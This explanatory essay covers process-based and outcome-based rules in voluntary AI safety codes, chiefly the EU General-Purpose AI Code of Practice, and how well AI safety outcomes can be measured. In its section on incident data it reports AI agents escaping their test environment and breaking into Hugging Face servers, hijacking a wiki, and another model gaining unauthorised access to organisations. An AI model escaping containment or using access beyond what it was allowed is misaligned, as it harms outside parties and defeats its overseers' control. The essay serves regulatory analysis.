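# Process-based and outcome-based compliance with voluntary AI safety codes, and how partial adopters can show equivalent safety

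## What is a voluntary AI safety code, and what does adopting part of one mean?

A voluntary AI safety code is a published set of recommended measures that companies developing AI models may choose to follow. The measures address severe harms, including help with building chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over a model. A code may recommend steps, such as having outsiders test a model before release, or results, such as keeping a given risk below a stated level. A company may also adopt only part of a code, following most of the recommendations, omitting some and replacing others with its own measures. This raises the question of whether its own measures are as safe as the ones it did not adopt.

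Codes exist largely because legislators find it hard to write detailed rules for a technology that changes so fast. According to *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025), specific rules become obsolete before anyone has implemented them, while vague rules leave companies unsure what counts as compliance. Standards bodies would normally supply the detail, but they can take years. A code is quicker to produce, and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) took about eleven months.

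### Codes with and without a law behind them

Some codes rely entirely on companies to keep their promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include setting up a framework for managing the risks of their models. The year before, the G7 countries had drawn up a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima Process. Prović notes that such codes work through optional adoption and public pressure. If a company drops part of its Seoul commitments, critics may object publicly, but the commitments give no authority the power to fine it.

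The EU Code differs because a statute stands behind it. The EU AI Act of 2024 lays duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, that is, every company that develops a model capable of a wide range of tasks and places it on the EU market. Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Further duties apply to models with systemic risk, which in the Act means a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, providers of these models must

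- evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers;
- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The article does not specify what counts as adequate or which methods reflect the state of the art. The EU Code fills in this detail. According to the European Commission, thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which drew more than 1,400 participants and over 1,600 written submissions. The finished text appeared on 10 July 2025 in three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few providers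 of the most advanced models; this chapter makes the EU Code a safety code. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, then judged the Code adequate. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 providers as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

### The legal status of the EU Code

Providers can choose whether to sign the Code, and the European Commission's FAQ on signing confirms that they can withdraw their signature at any time. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act bind them whether or not they sign. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act.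 The Commission says the Code itself "does not impose obligations".

Signatories can show compliance more easily. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) says it will focus enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it may treat commitments they have carried out as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. Providers outside the Code must report and explain their measures, and they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Prović, who works at the AI Office, also points to a less formal pressure to sign, because the Code shows how the Commission will probably interpret the Act. A non-signatory that departs far from the Code is therefore likely to have to argue against the regulator's own reading of the law.

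*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, offers the Code as a guide for demonstrating compliance, but says that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory could in principle carry out every measure and still fall short of Article 55.

Providers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard gives them a presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under EU product law, a company that complies with one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, unless an authority shows otherwise. Article 53(4) deals with codes and standards in consecutive sentences, which may be why their legal effects are easily confused. In the current text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers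 "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, while compliance with a harmonised standard "grants providers the presumption of conformity" for the obligations the standard covers. Providers that use neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Article 55(2) has the same rule for models with systemic risk.

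Some commentators have confused the two. For instance, Henry Papadatos's guest commentary for AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), says that companies following the Code gain a presumption of conformity with Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission had already ruled this out while the Code was being drafted, in its questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. A recital to the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, has since confirmed that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity (Council of the European Union and European Parliament, 2026). For that reason, the legislators removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal implementing act, which would have given it "general validity" across the Union. Under the amended EU AI Act, the Commission assesses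 whether a code is adequate and publishes the result, and providers may rely on a code it finds adequate. Descriptions from 2025, including the Commission's own guidelines, still mention approval by implementing act.

Papadatos's slip is small in everyday terms, since the Commission does intend to ask less of signatories, but it matters once somebody disputes that a provider complies. The AI Office would have to rebut a presumption of compliance, whereas adherence to the Code is evidence, which the Office may find insufficient. A company that has adopted only part of the Code has less of this evidence.

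### Three forms of partial adoption

Partial adoption means following some of a code's recommendations and omitting or replacing others. Companies can partially adopt the EU Code in three ways, which put them in different legal positions.

A company can sign some chapters of the Code and not others. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other adequate means that it meets the Article 53 duties on transparency and copyright. The EU AI Act itself provides only for the reverse case. Under Article 56, a provider whose models pose no systemic risk may limit its adherence to the Article 53 duties. The European Commission has in effect extended this option by letting any provider opt out of a chapter, though the provider then loses the benefit of the Code for that chapter's subject. The Commission mentions opt-outs only for whole chapters, and its guidelines describe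 no way to sign the Safety and Security chapter without, for example, the commitment on incident reporting.

A company can also sign a chapter and then replace particular measures in it. The Code explicitly allows this for the security mitigations recommended in its appendices, provided the signatory justifies the change in its Model Report, the document in which it explains to the AI Office why a model's systemic risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.3, the justification must cover how the alternative measures "achieve the respective mitigation objectives", meaning the purposes the recommended mitigations serve. A signatory that does this convincingly is still keeping its commitments under the Code.

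Outside security, signatories have less support for substituting their own methods. Samwald and colleagues recognise in a recital that providers may be able to demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means" that are more efficient, and they want such innovations to be considered for wider adoption. The recital encourages alternatives but does not release signatories from any measure. A signatory that replaces, for example, a recommended step in its risk analysis can cite the recital in support, but the Code has no general counterpart to the security clause that specifies what the signatory must prove.

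Signatories that have adopted the whole code but not finished carrying it out are different from partial adopters. The AI Office accepted that companies might need time after signing, particularly for the cybersecurity measures, and said it would regard them as acting in good faith. The Commission promised leniency for the first year and said it would enforce full compliance with the Act from 2 August 2026.

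Finally, a company can follow part of the Code without signing it, as Meta and other non-signatories are free to do. For example, a provider might run the model evaluations set out in the Code but use its own procedures for security and incident reporting. The European Commission expects such a provider to explain how its measures ensure compliance with the Act. It gives the example of a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. The Commission does not say there how large a gap it would tolerate, or what would make up for one.

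### Equivalent to what?

A company that replaces a recommended measure will usually want to claim equivalence, meaning that its alternative achieves the objective at least as well as the original. This claim is hard to assess until someone specifies the standard the alternative must meet. It might have to match the recommended measure, fulfil the objective behind it, or satisfy the legal duty that the code is meant to implement.

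The answers can differ widely. Suppose a code recommends that two employees approve every transfer of a model's weights out of the company's servers. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The rule's stated objective is to prevent any single insider from stealing the model. Instead of adopting this rule, one company limits how fast data can leave its servers, so that copying the weights would take months.

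If the reference point is the recommended measure, the company has to show that the cap prevents at least as much theft as the approval rule would. The cap may well work better against outside hackers and worse against insiders. To weigh these differences, the company needs to know how well the approval rule works, which quite possibly nobody has measured. If the reference point is the objective, the company can ignore the approval rule, but it may fail outright. If one administrator can lift the cap alone, that person can still steal the model, however well the cap works against everyone else. If the reference point is the legal duty, the same company might pass, because Article 55 requires adequate protection of the model without specifying a particular control, and close monitoring of administrators might make up for the cap's weakness against insiders.

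Conversely, an alternative might equal the recommended measure in every respect and still leave the provider in breach of the Act, because the measure is outdated or was never sufficient for a model as capable as the provider's. In practice, this is what the drafters mean when they state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

All three reference points occur in the EU system. A signatory that replaces a listed security mitigation is judged against the objective. Providers outside the Code are judged against the legal duty, as is xAI on copyright. Yet the gap analysis that the Commission suggests to providers outside the Code compares their measures with the Code's measures, not with the legal duty. A gap is therefore not in itself a breach of the Act, and finding no gaps does not prove compliance. The recital on "equal or superior" outcomes does not specify what the outcomes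 should be compared with. The drafters presumably meant the outcomes that the recommended measures would have produced, in which case a provider relying on the recital still has to estimate how well those measures work.

If no law backs a code, companies that adopt it have no legal duty to follow it. A company that signed the Seoul commitments can compare its substitute measure with a commitment's wording or its purpose, but no regulator is responsible for deciding whether the substitute is equivalent.

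None of the three reference points is clearly the right one. The recommended measure is the most concrete, but holding companies to it ties them to what the drafters knew in 2025. Objectives leave room for better methods, but the drafters must have stated them precisely enough that a company could fail to meet them. The legal duty takes precedence in law, but "adequate" is hard to test against. A company that chooses a reference point after seeing its own results will often find one it meets, so the choice must be made before anyone collects the evidence.

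## How do process-based and outcome-based rules differ?

A code could require two employees to approve every transfer of a model's weights, which specifies the step a company must take. It could instead require that no single insider be able to steal the weights, and leave the method to the company. A third option is to require the company to study how an insider might steal the weights, plan its own defences and follow the plan. All three rules have the same objective, but only the approval rule would require a company that prefers to cap outgoing data to justify the cap as a substitute.

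Researchers in law and public policy have studied these designs in binding regulation for decades, mainly in food safety, industrial accidents and pollution. Their classification applies fairly easily to voluntary codes because it depends only on what a rule requires a company to do, but their findings about what makes companies comply are harder to apply.

### Prescriptive, outcome-based and management-based rules

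Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify rules by the stage of a company's work they intervene in. A company plans, acts and produces outputs, including side effects on the public such as pollution or injuries. A prescriptive rule, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based, intervenes when the company acts, by specifying the equipment it must use or the steps it must follow. An outcome-based rule, which many regulators call performance-based, sets an output that the company must reach or avoid. For example, a regulator may limit workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical and let employers decide how to stay under the limit. A management-based rule intervenes at the planning stage by requiring the company to analyse its own risks, choose its own measures and, usually, carry them out. Prescriptive and management-based rules are both process-based, because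 both specify what a company must do.

The best-known management-based rule comes from food safety. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP. Each plant must list what could contaminate the food at each stage of production, identify the points where it can remove or reduce each hazard, and set a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It must also decide how often to check each limit and what to do after a breach, and keep records that inspectors can read. The government doesn't choose the limits or the equipment.

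The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 report on high-hazard industries, points out that companies under a management-based rule may choose their own controls but may not replace the planning with some other activity. A meat plant can swap one method of killing bacteria for another, but it breaks the rule if it skips the hazard analysis because it has bought excellent equipment, even if its meat is safe. Under an AI code of this type, a company would likewise find it easier to justify an unusual safeguard than an unusual way of analysing risk.

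According to The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), people sometimes mislabel management-based rules as performance-based, presumably because both let the company choose its controls. But a company can satisfy a management-based rule without anybody measuring its performance. It needs a sound plan and records showing that it followed the plan.

### When each type works

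Coglianese and Lazer assume that a regulator wants to reach its goal at the lowest total cost, including the cost of working out the right rule and checking compliance. If information were free, any type of rule would do, because a government could write an endlessly detailed prescriptive rule and revise it whenever the technology changed. In practice, the choice of rule depends on what the regulator can find out cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer focus on two conditions: whether the regulator can measure the outcome, or something closely correlated with it, and whether the companies are alike, meaning that most operate in similar ways and their technology stays fairly stable over time.

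| | Companies alike, technology stable | Companies varied or technology changing |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome cheap to measure | Prescriptive or outcome-based | Outcome-based |
| Outcome costly to measure | Prescriptive | Management-based |

Chemical plants belong in the bottom right cell. No laboratory test shows whether a plant handles its chemicals safely, and major accidents are too rare to be a useful measure of safety. The plants also differ too much for one set of instructions to suit them all. The US workplace safety rule on hazardous chemical processes applied to more than 25,000 facilities, from drug factories to public wastewater works.

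Coglianese and Lazer also assume that a company usually knows more than the regulator about how its own operations create risk. A management-based rule uses this knowledge by making the company do the analysis. But the same knowledge makes it easier for the company to hide risks. If a hazard is expensive to fix and only the company's own experts could spot it, the company may well leave it out of the plan, and an inspector is unlikely to notice.

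These conditions can vary from one hazard to the next within a single industry. The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, another chapter of the 2018 report, describes how the US pipeline regulator uses all three types of rule. Engineers understand external corrosion well and can prevent it in much the same way everywhere, so the regulator requires operators to run a low-voltage current through the steel. For bursts caused by excess pressure, it provides a formula for the maximum safe pressure, and designers can choose any combination of steel and wall thickness that stays within it. Damage from diggers and ploughs depends on who lives and works near the pipe, so the regulator requires each operator to write its own prevention programme and to join a system that people must call before they dig. A drafter of a safety code could likewise choose a type of rule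 for each hazard instead of one type for the whole code.

Not all companies want the flexibility of management-based rules. The large multinationals that drill offshore generally prefer these rules. However, the pipeline regulator extended its management requirements to gas distribution, which includes hundreds of small utilities with few engineers. According to the National Academies, many of these utilities complained that the requirements were impractical and preferred prescriptive rules, which at least specified what they had to do.

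### Incentives to plan honestly

A regulator that relies on companies' own plans must give them a reason to plan thoroughly. Coglianese and Lazer model the decision in two stages. A company first decides whether to pay the cost of planning, *C*. Only after planning does it learn *M*, its net gain or loss from carrying out the plan, so when it decides whether to plan it has to rely on the expected value, *E(M)*. The regulator can impose an expected penalty *P₁* for not planning and an expected penalty *P₂* for planning but not following through. It follows that the company will

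- plan if *E(M)* − *C* is greater than −*P₁*;
- carry out the plan if *M* is greater than −*P₂*.

If both penalties are zero, the company plans only when it expects to profit and carries out the plan only when doing so is profitable. A voluntary scheme is enough when both steps are profitable. Coglianese and Lazer cite the European Eco-Management and Audit Scheme, which many companies joined because cutting waste can also cut costs. They think the opposite case is probably the most common, where neither planning nor implementation is profitable and the regulator must enforce both.

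Massachusetts's Toxics Use Reduction Act requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to look for ways to use less, but not to act on what they find. In one survey, about 80% of facilities still carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. This suggests that required planning can uncover savings that companies had not bothered to look for, though the 80% could include facilities that carried out only a few of their projects.

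Forcing companies to carry out their plans without also requiring them to plan can backfire, as an example from Coglianese and Lazer shows. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. Its expected gain from planning, *E(M)*, is then $100,000, and it will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose the regulator forces companies to carry out whatever their plans show to be worthwhile for the public, and the company sees a further 10% chance of discovering a measure that would cost it $2 million. *E(M)* falls to $100,000 − $200,000 = −$100,000, so the company is better off not planning, even if planning is free. A code that binds companies to their own plans can therefore discourage them from searching thoroughly for risks, unless it also requires the planning and lets outsiders inspect it.

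When no law backs a code, as with the Seoul commitments, both penalties are close to zero apart from bad publicity. The model implies that under such a code, companies will mostly do the safety work they would find worthwhile anyway. Coglianese and Lazer add that some companies may adopt voluntary management programmes purely for public relations.

### Vague and exact rules

The distinction between process and outcome is easily confused with the distinction between general principles and specific rules. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply the second distinction to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. One of their principles is that these systems "should be safe and secure", and one of their rules is that developers must follow a particular protocol when evaluating systems for dangerous capabilities. Prović describes a trade-off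 between rules that go out of date and principles that leave companies unsure how to comply. Schuett and colleagues add that specific rules cost less to enforce but encourage box-ticking, while principles suit a regulator that does not yet know which behaviour it wants. They treat the choice as a spectrum, so some requirements can be more specific than others, and each can become more or less specific over time.

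Their principle happens to state an outcome and their rule happens to state a process. This combination is common in discussions of AI, and it makes the two distinctions look like one. Existing law has examples of all four combinations:

| | Vague | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Make "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals (Massachusetts) | Write operating instructions on eight listed subjects, including emergency shutdown, and retrain staff at least every three years (US chemical accident rules) |
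| Outcome | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards (US workplace safety law) | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level |

The two process rules come from Coglianese and Lazer, and the two outcome rules come from the National Academies. Both process rules are management-based, and they show that a regulator can write this type of rule in vague or exact terms.

Many of the usual objections to process rules apply only to exact ones. A rule that names a particular test will go out of date, but a duty to use the best available tests need not. Similarly, companies' complaint that outcome rules leave them uncertain applies only to vague ones. The operator of a power station with a numerical emissions limit knows exactly what it has to achieve. But an exact outcome rule can also go out of date, if the number or the test behind it no longer reflects the harm.

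This choice is especially hard for drafters of management-based rules. As Coglianese and Lazer explain, inspectors cannot enforce a word like "appropriate" consistently, and some may interpret it in the company's favour. But if the drafters specify everything, companies lose the flexibility that justified the approach. Some regulators therefore keep the binding rule general and put the detail in guidance that companies may depart from. Similarly, Article 55 sets the general duties and the EU Code supplies the detail. The risk is that companies and inspectors come to treat the guidance as binding.

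### How well do process rules work?

Critics of process rules argue that companies can carry out every required step without becoming any safer. The early years of HACCP suggest that management-based rules, under which companies write their own plans, have the same weakness. Coglianese and Lazer report that the US Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors once a year and usually looked at a single product line. About half the time this line was not running, so the inspector saw only paperwork. Three years after the programme began, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rules.

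The Department of Agriculture did little better, even though it had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant. When it reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of these had an incomplete hazard analysis. The sample covered less than 1% of all plants and may not be typical. But the department's inspectors had trained for visual checks of carcasses, and they could tell whether a plant was following its safety plan but not whether the plan was adequate.

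Food nevertheless seems to have become safer. After HACCP began, the share of meat samples containing *Salmonella* fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, and recorded illness from seven major bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These are before-and-after figures, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge, so other changes over the same years may explain part of these declines.

*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui, 2011) shows how much this can matter. It followed 7,157 US manufacturing plants from 1988 to 2003, as states introduced pollution-prevention programmes. On average, plants released 39% less toxic material after their state adopted a programme. After allowing for general trends and differences between plants, Bui estimated that the programmes reduced releases by only 11.5 to 12.4%. The programmes consisted mostly of technical help,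 grants, fees and reporting penalties, so the study does not directly test compulsory planning, but it suggests that the raw HACCP figures could overstate HACCP's effect several times over.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) is the most relevant test of planning laws. Bennear compared just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time, across the 14 US states that adopted such laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s and the states that did not. Plants under the planning laws cut their total toxic releases by more than other plants did, and they were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. This is considerably stronger evidence than a fall in releases in one state after a new law, because a nationwide improvement in technology would have affected both groups.

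Even so, the study compares having planning laws with having none, so it does not show that they work better than a prescriptive rule or an emissions limit. It also relies on companies' own reports to the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register, and regulators have trouble checking those reports. Bui found that penalties for failing to report generally had little effect, except for substances that regulators could easily monitor. Some of the measured improvement could therefore be a change in reporting, although I doubt this explains Bennear's finding that plants also changed how they worked.

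Routine pollution may also be a poor guide to rare disasters. The National Academies note that offshore operators can reduce everyday injuries without much affecting the factors that lead to explosions and capsizings. AI safety codes are mainly about rare disasters, for which there is no study like Bennear's.

Obsolescence is a bigger problem for prescriptive rules than for management-based ones, which let a company revise its own plan when the technology changes. Supporters of process rules can also reply that an inspector can check a step before anything goes wrong.

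### How well do outcome rules work?

Outcome rules are attractive because they target what the public cares about, or something close to it. Companies can look for the cheapest way to comply, and the regulator doesn't need to know what that is. Two well-known failures show how outcome rules can go wrong.

New Zealand replaced prescriptive building rules with an outcome-based code in the early 1990s. Outside walls had to keep out water that could cause damage, but builders could choose how. Many used new kinds of cladding that trapped water behind the surface, and the timber frames rotted. The damage often took years to appear, by which time some of the builders had gone out of business. According to a 2009 estimate for the government, about 42,000 homes were affected, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion. The political scientist Peter May treated the affair as a failure of accountability, because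 the code gave builders freedom without anyone reliably holding them to the result. Changes to building standards in the 1990s also contributed by allowing untreated framing timber, which rots more easily.

Volkswagen's diesel cars had to meet an outcome-based rule, a numerical limit on nitrogen oxide emissions. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, and from 2009 the company sold cars with software that detected the test and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit. The fraud became public in 2015, after university researchers measured emissions during ordinary driving. Cary Coglianese, the legal scholar behind much of the work on management-based rules, has discussed the case as an example of gaming an outcome test.

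New Zealand's standard was too vague for inspectors to apply confidently to an unfamiliar wall, while the one Volkswagen faced was exact enough for engineers to program cars to cheat it. When a regulator makes an outcome rule more exact, companies get more certainty, but the rule also becomes easier to game.

Defenders of outcome rules can answer that companies also game process rules, for example by falsifying records, and that regulators can make tests harder to recognise. In the Volkswagen case, US law also separately banned devices that disable emission controls outside the test. This ban is a prescriptive rule meant to prevent cheating on the outcome test.

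Late detection is a harder problem to solve when the outcome is a catastrophe. Penalties after the event may not deter a company that thinks the event will never happen, or that would go bankrupt before paying. Regulators can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing an outcome they can test in advance. For instance, the National Academies mention rules that require a building's owner to demonstrate that everyone can get out within a set time, which can be tested without a fire. Whether AI developers have an equally reliable test is a separate question.

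### The argument for management-based AI rules

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI mainly needs management-based rules. Regulators can write uniform rules only for a fairly stable class of products whose problems have well-understood causes. AI systems differ in their design, training data and uses, and all of these change quickly. A fixed design standard would therefore fit many systems badly, and so would a uniform performance test, at least for general-purpose models. Coglianese and Crum make an exception for narrow applications such as AI braking systems, which regulators can test in the same way as any other brakes.

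Coglianese and Crum would require companies to document what their systems are for, identify possible failures, test for them and keep monitoring after release, with outside audits of the whole process. They would keep prescriptive rules where the right response is clear, such as making a chatbot give a crisis line to a user who asks about self-harm. They admit that companies may "go through the motions", so they consider audits necessary. One of their examples is the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. They suggest that a reviewer of the company's safety plan might have recommended more testing at night, though this is conjecture.

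Their argument from variety is weaker for a safety code than for AI in general. Much of the variety they describe is between uses as different as film recommendations and cancer screening, whereas the few providers covered by the EU Code's Safety and Security chapter build broadly similar models. By Coglianese and Lazer's test, these companies are fairly alike at any one time, but their technology is far from stable. This favours management-based rules for matters that change quickly and leaves more room for prescriptive rules on those that change slowly, perhaps including some basic security controls.

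The small number of AI developers also makes oversight easier. The Department of Agriculture had thousands of plans to review, and two of its offices expected to need up to five more years to finish. A regulator with only a handful of developers to oversee could read every plan closely, if it had staff who could judge them.

Schuett and colleagues make this condition explicit. They recommend starting with general principles under close oversight, urgently building regulators' expertise, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves. They assume, among other things, that regulators have limited expertise, and that they are still better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The case of the meat inspectors, who could not assess the plans they were given, gives reason to doubt the second assumption. If AI regulators are in the same position, exact rules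 become more attractive despite their faults, because an inspector can check compliance without judging whether the company's own plan is sound.

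## Can AI safety outcomes be measured well enough to regulate by them?

Coglianese and Lazer recommend outcome-based rules only where a regulator can cheaply measure the outcome or something closely correlated with it. Whether AI safety meets this condition depends on what "outcome" means, since people use the word for three different things:

- harm that has occurred, such as a death or the theft of a model;
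- estimated risk, such as a 1% chance per year that a model helps someone carry out a mass-casualty attack;
- a score on a safety test, such as the share of dangerous biology questions that a model answers correctly.

The public cares about harm, but a regulator that waits for severe harm acts too late. Risk estimates can be made before harm occurs, but they depend on assumptions. Test scores are available before release, but they are useful only if they predict what happens afterwards. The EU Code uses all three. Signatories report serious incidents, estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and define risk tiers by measurable capabilities.

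### Estimated risk

The Code (Samwald et al.) lets signatories express their risk estimates as a label such as "moderate" or "critical", a pairing such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. A regulator could not enforce a common ceiling on these estimates, because one provider's "moderate" may be another's "critical".

Requiring providers to state risks as numbers would make their estimates look comparable, but nobody could check them. Anyone can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rains on days when the forecast gave a 10% chance. If a provider puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% a year, and the risk stays constant, the average wait for a catastrophe is a thousand years. Even if the true risk is 1%, the next few years will most likely pass without one, just as they would at 0.1%.

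To account for uncertainty, the Code requires signatories to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for future improvements in the model, errors in their assessments and the possibility that someone will circumvent their safeguards. But the Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", and each signatory sets its own. The AI Office can usefully question the reasoning behind such an estimate, but it cannot treat the estimate as a fixed limit for all signatories.

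### What a clean record proves

A long run without failures seems like better evidence, and statisticians have a simple way to work out how much it proves. Suppose a safeguard fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

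(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a safeguard never fails in *n* independent trials, its failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This is known as the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can claim a failure rate of at most 1%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials do not show this. If the safeguard fails in one of the 300 trials, the bound rises to about 1.6%. To show that a safeguard fails at most once in a million trials, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure.

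A developer can probably afford to run three million automated prompts, but it cannot run three million studies in which novices attempt a laboratory task with a model's help. Even with automated prompts, it is hard to get independent results. If a tester writes ten harmful requests and has a program reword each one 30 times, the 300 results may provide little more evidence than ten would.

The trials must also resemble real use, where attackers search for a wording that works and share it, rather than choosing prompts at random. Once they find one, the safeguard may fail against it almost every time, however low its average failure rate was in testing.

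The same arithmetic shows why the absence of AI catastrophes is weak evidence of safety. Suppose twelve frontier models have each been in use for two years, or 24 model-years in total, without causing a catastrophe. The upper bound on the annual risk per model is then about 12%. No regulator would accept a risk that high, but the record is too short to rule it out. Newer models are also more capable than those in the record, so even this bound may not apply to them.

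### Incidents as outcome data

Less severe incidents happen more often and might make a better measure. But an incident is counted only if somebody notices it, traces it to an AI model and judges it serious enough to report. A breach in July 2026 shows how much the count depends on these steps.

During internal cybersecurity tests, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the agents' first unintended internet access to 26 May and says that an internal team saw such activity later that month. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. In July the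 agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day.

At the end of June, the agents had escaped but had not yet broken into Hugging Face. A regulator that counted only harm to outsiders would have had no reason to worry about OpenAI. The Code calls this a near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss can oblige a signatory to update its Model Report, and data on near misses may belong in the report on a later serious incident. But the Code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss by itself.

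Signatories must send an initial report within two days if their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These deadlines run from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. Hugging Face logged over 17,000 events during the intrusion but could not determine which model was responsible, according to Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*. If OpenAI had not made the connection, the breach might never have been counted as an incident caused by its models. A company that monitors its models badly can therefore have a better incident record than one that monitors them well.

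Commentators also disagree about whether EU law required OpenAI to report the breach. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the think tank cep, points out that Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was for internal research only. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. If Sol was already on the EU market, the Act might cover this breach but not an identical one by the research model alone.

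The threshold for a "serious incident" is also unclear. The Act's definition covers deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined. The definition does not list cyberattacks as such, although the Code gives them their own reporting deadline.

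OpenAI's other incidents show that a regulator counting formal reports could miss some incidents and include others with no demonstrated measurable harm. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the company had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it. OpenAI did file one after its agents hijacked a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which says that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm.

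Penalising companies for each report would make the data worse by giving them a reason to report less. The Commission seems to recognise this. It says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Elsewhere, the data are thinner. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of mandatory reporting among the gaps in UK regulation. METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log such incidents systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging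 Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Incidents still give regulators a reason to investigate. After the Hugging Face breach and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations, the AI Office asked both companies for information. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Its first requests under its new powers are about the companies' processes, covering security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

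### What safety tests can miss

Test scores avoid some of these problems, because a company can produce them before release and an outsider can repeat the test. But a low score on a test of dangerous abilities may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough to draw out everything the model can do, which researchers call under-elicitation.

If a model completes a dangerous task in 2% of independent attempts, a tester who gives it one attempt will almost certainly record a failure, while a user who gives it 100 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. Users may also add search tools or further training that the tester left out. A high score is therefore fairly strong evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is weak evidence that it does not. A rule that required developers to keep the score below a limit would reward those that tested least thoroughly.

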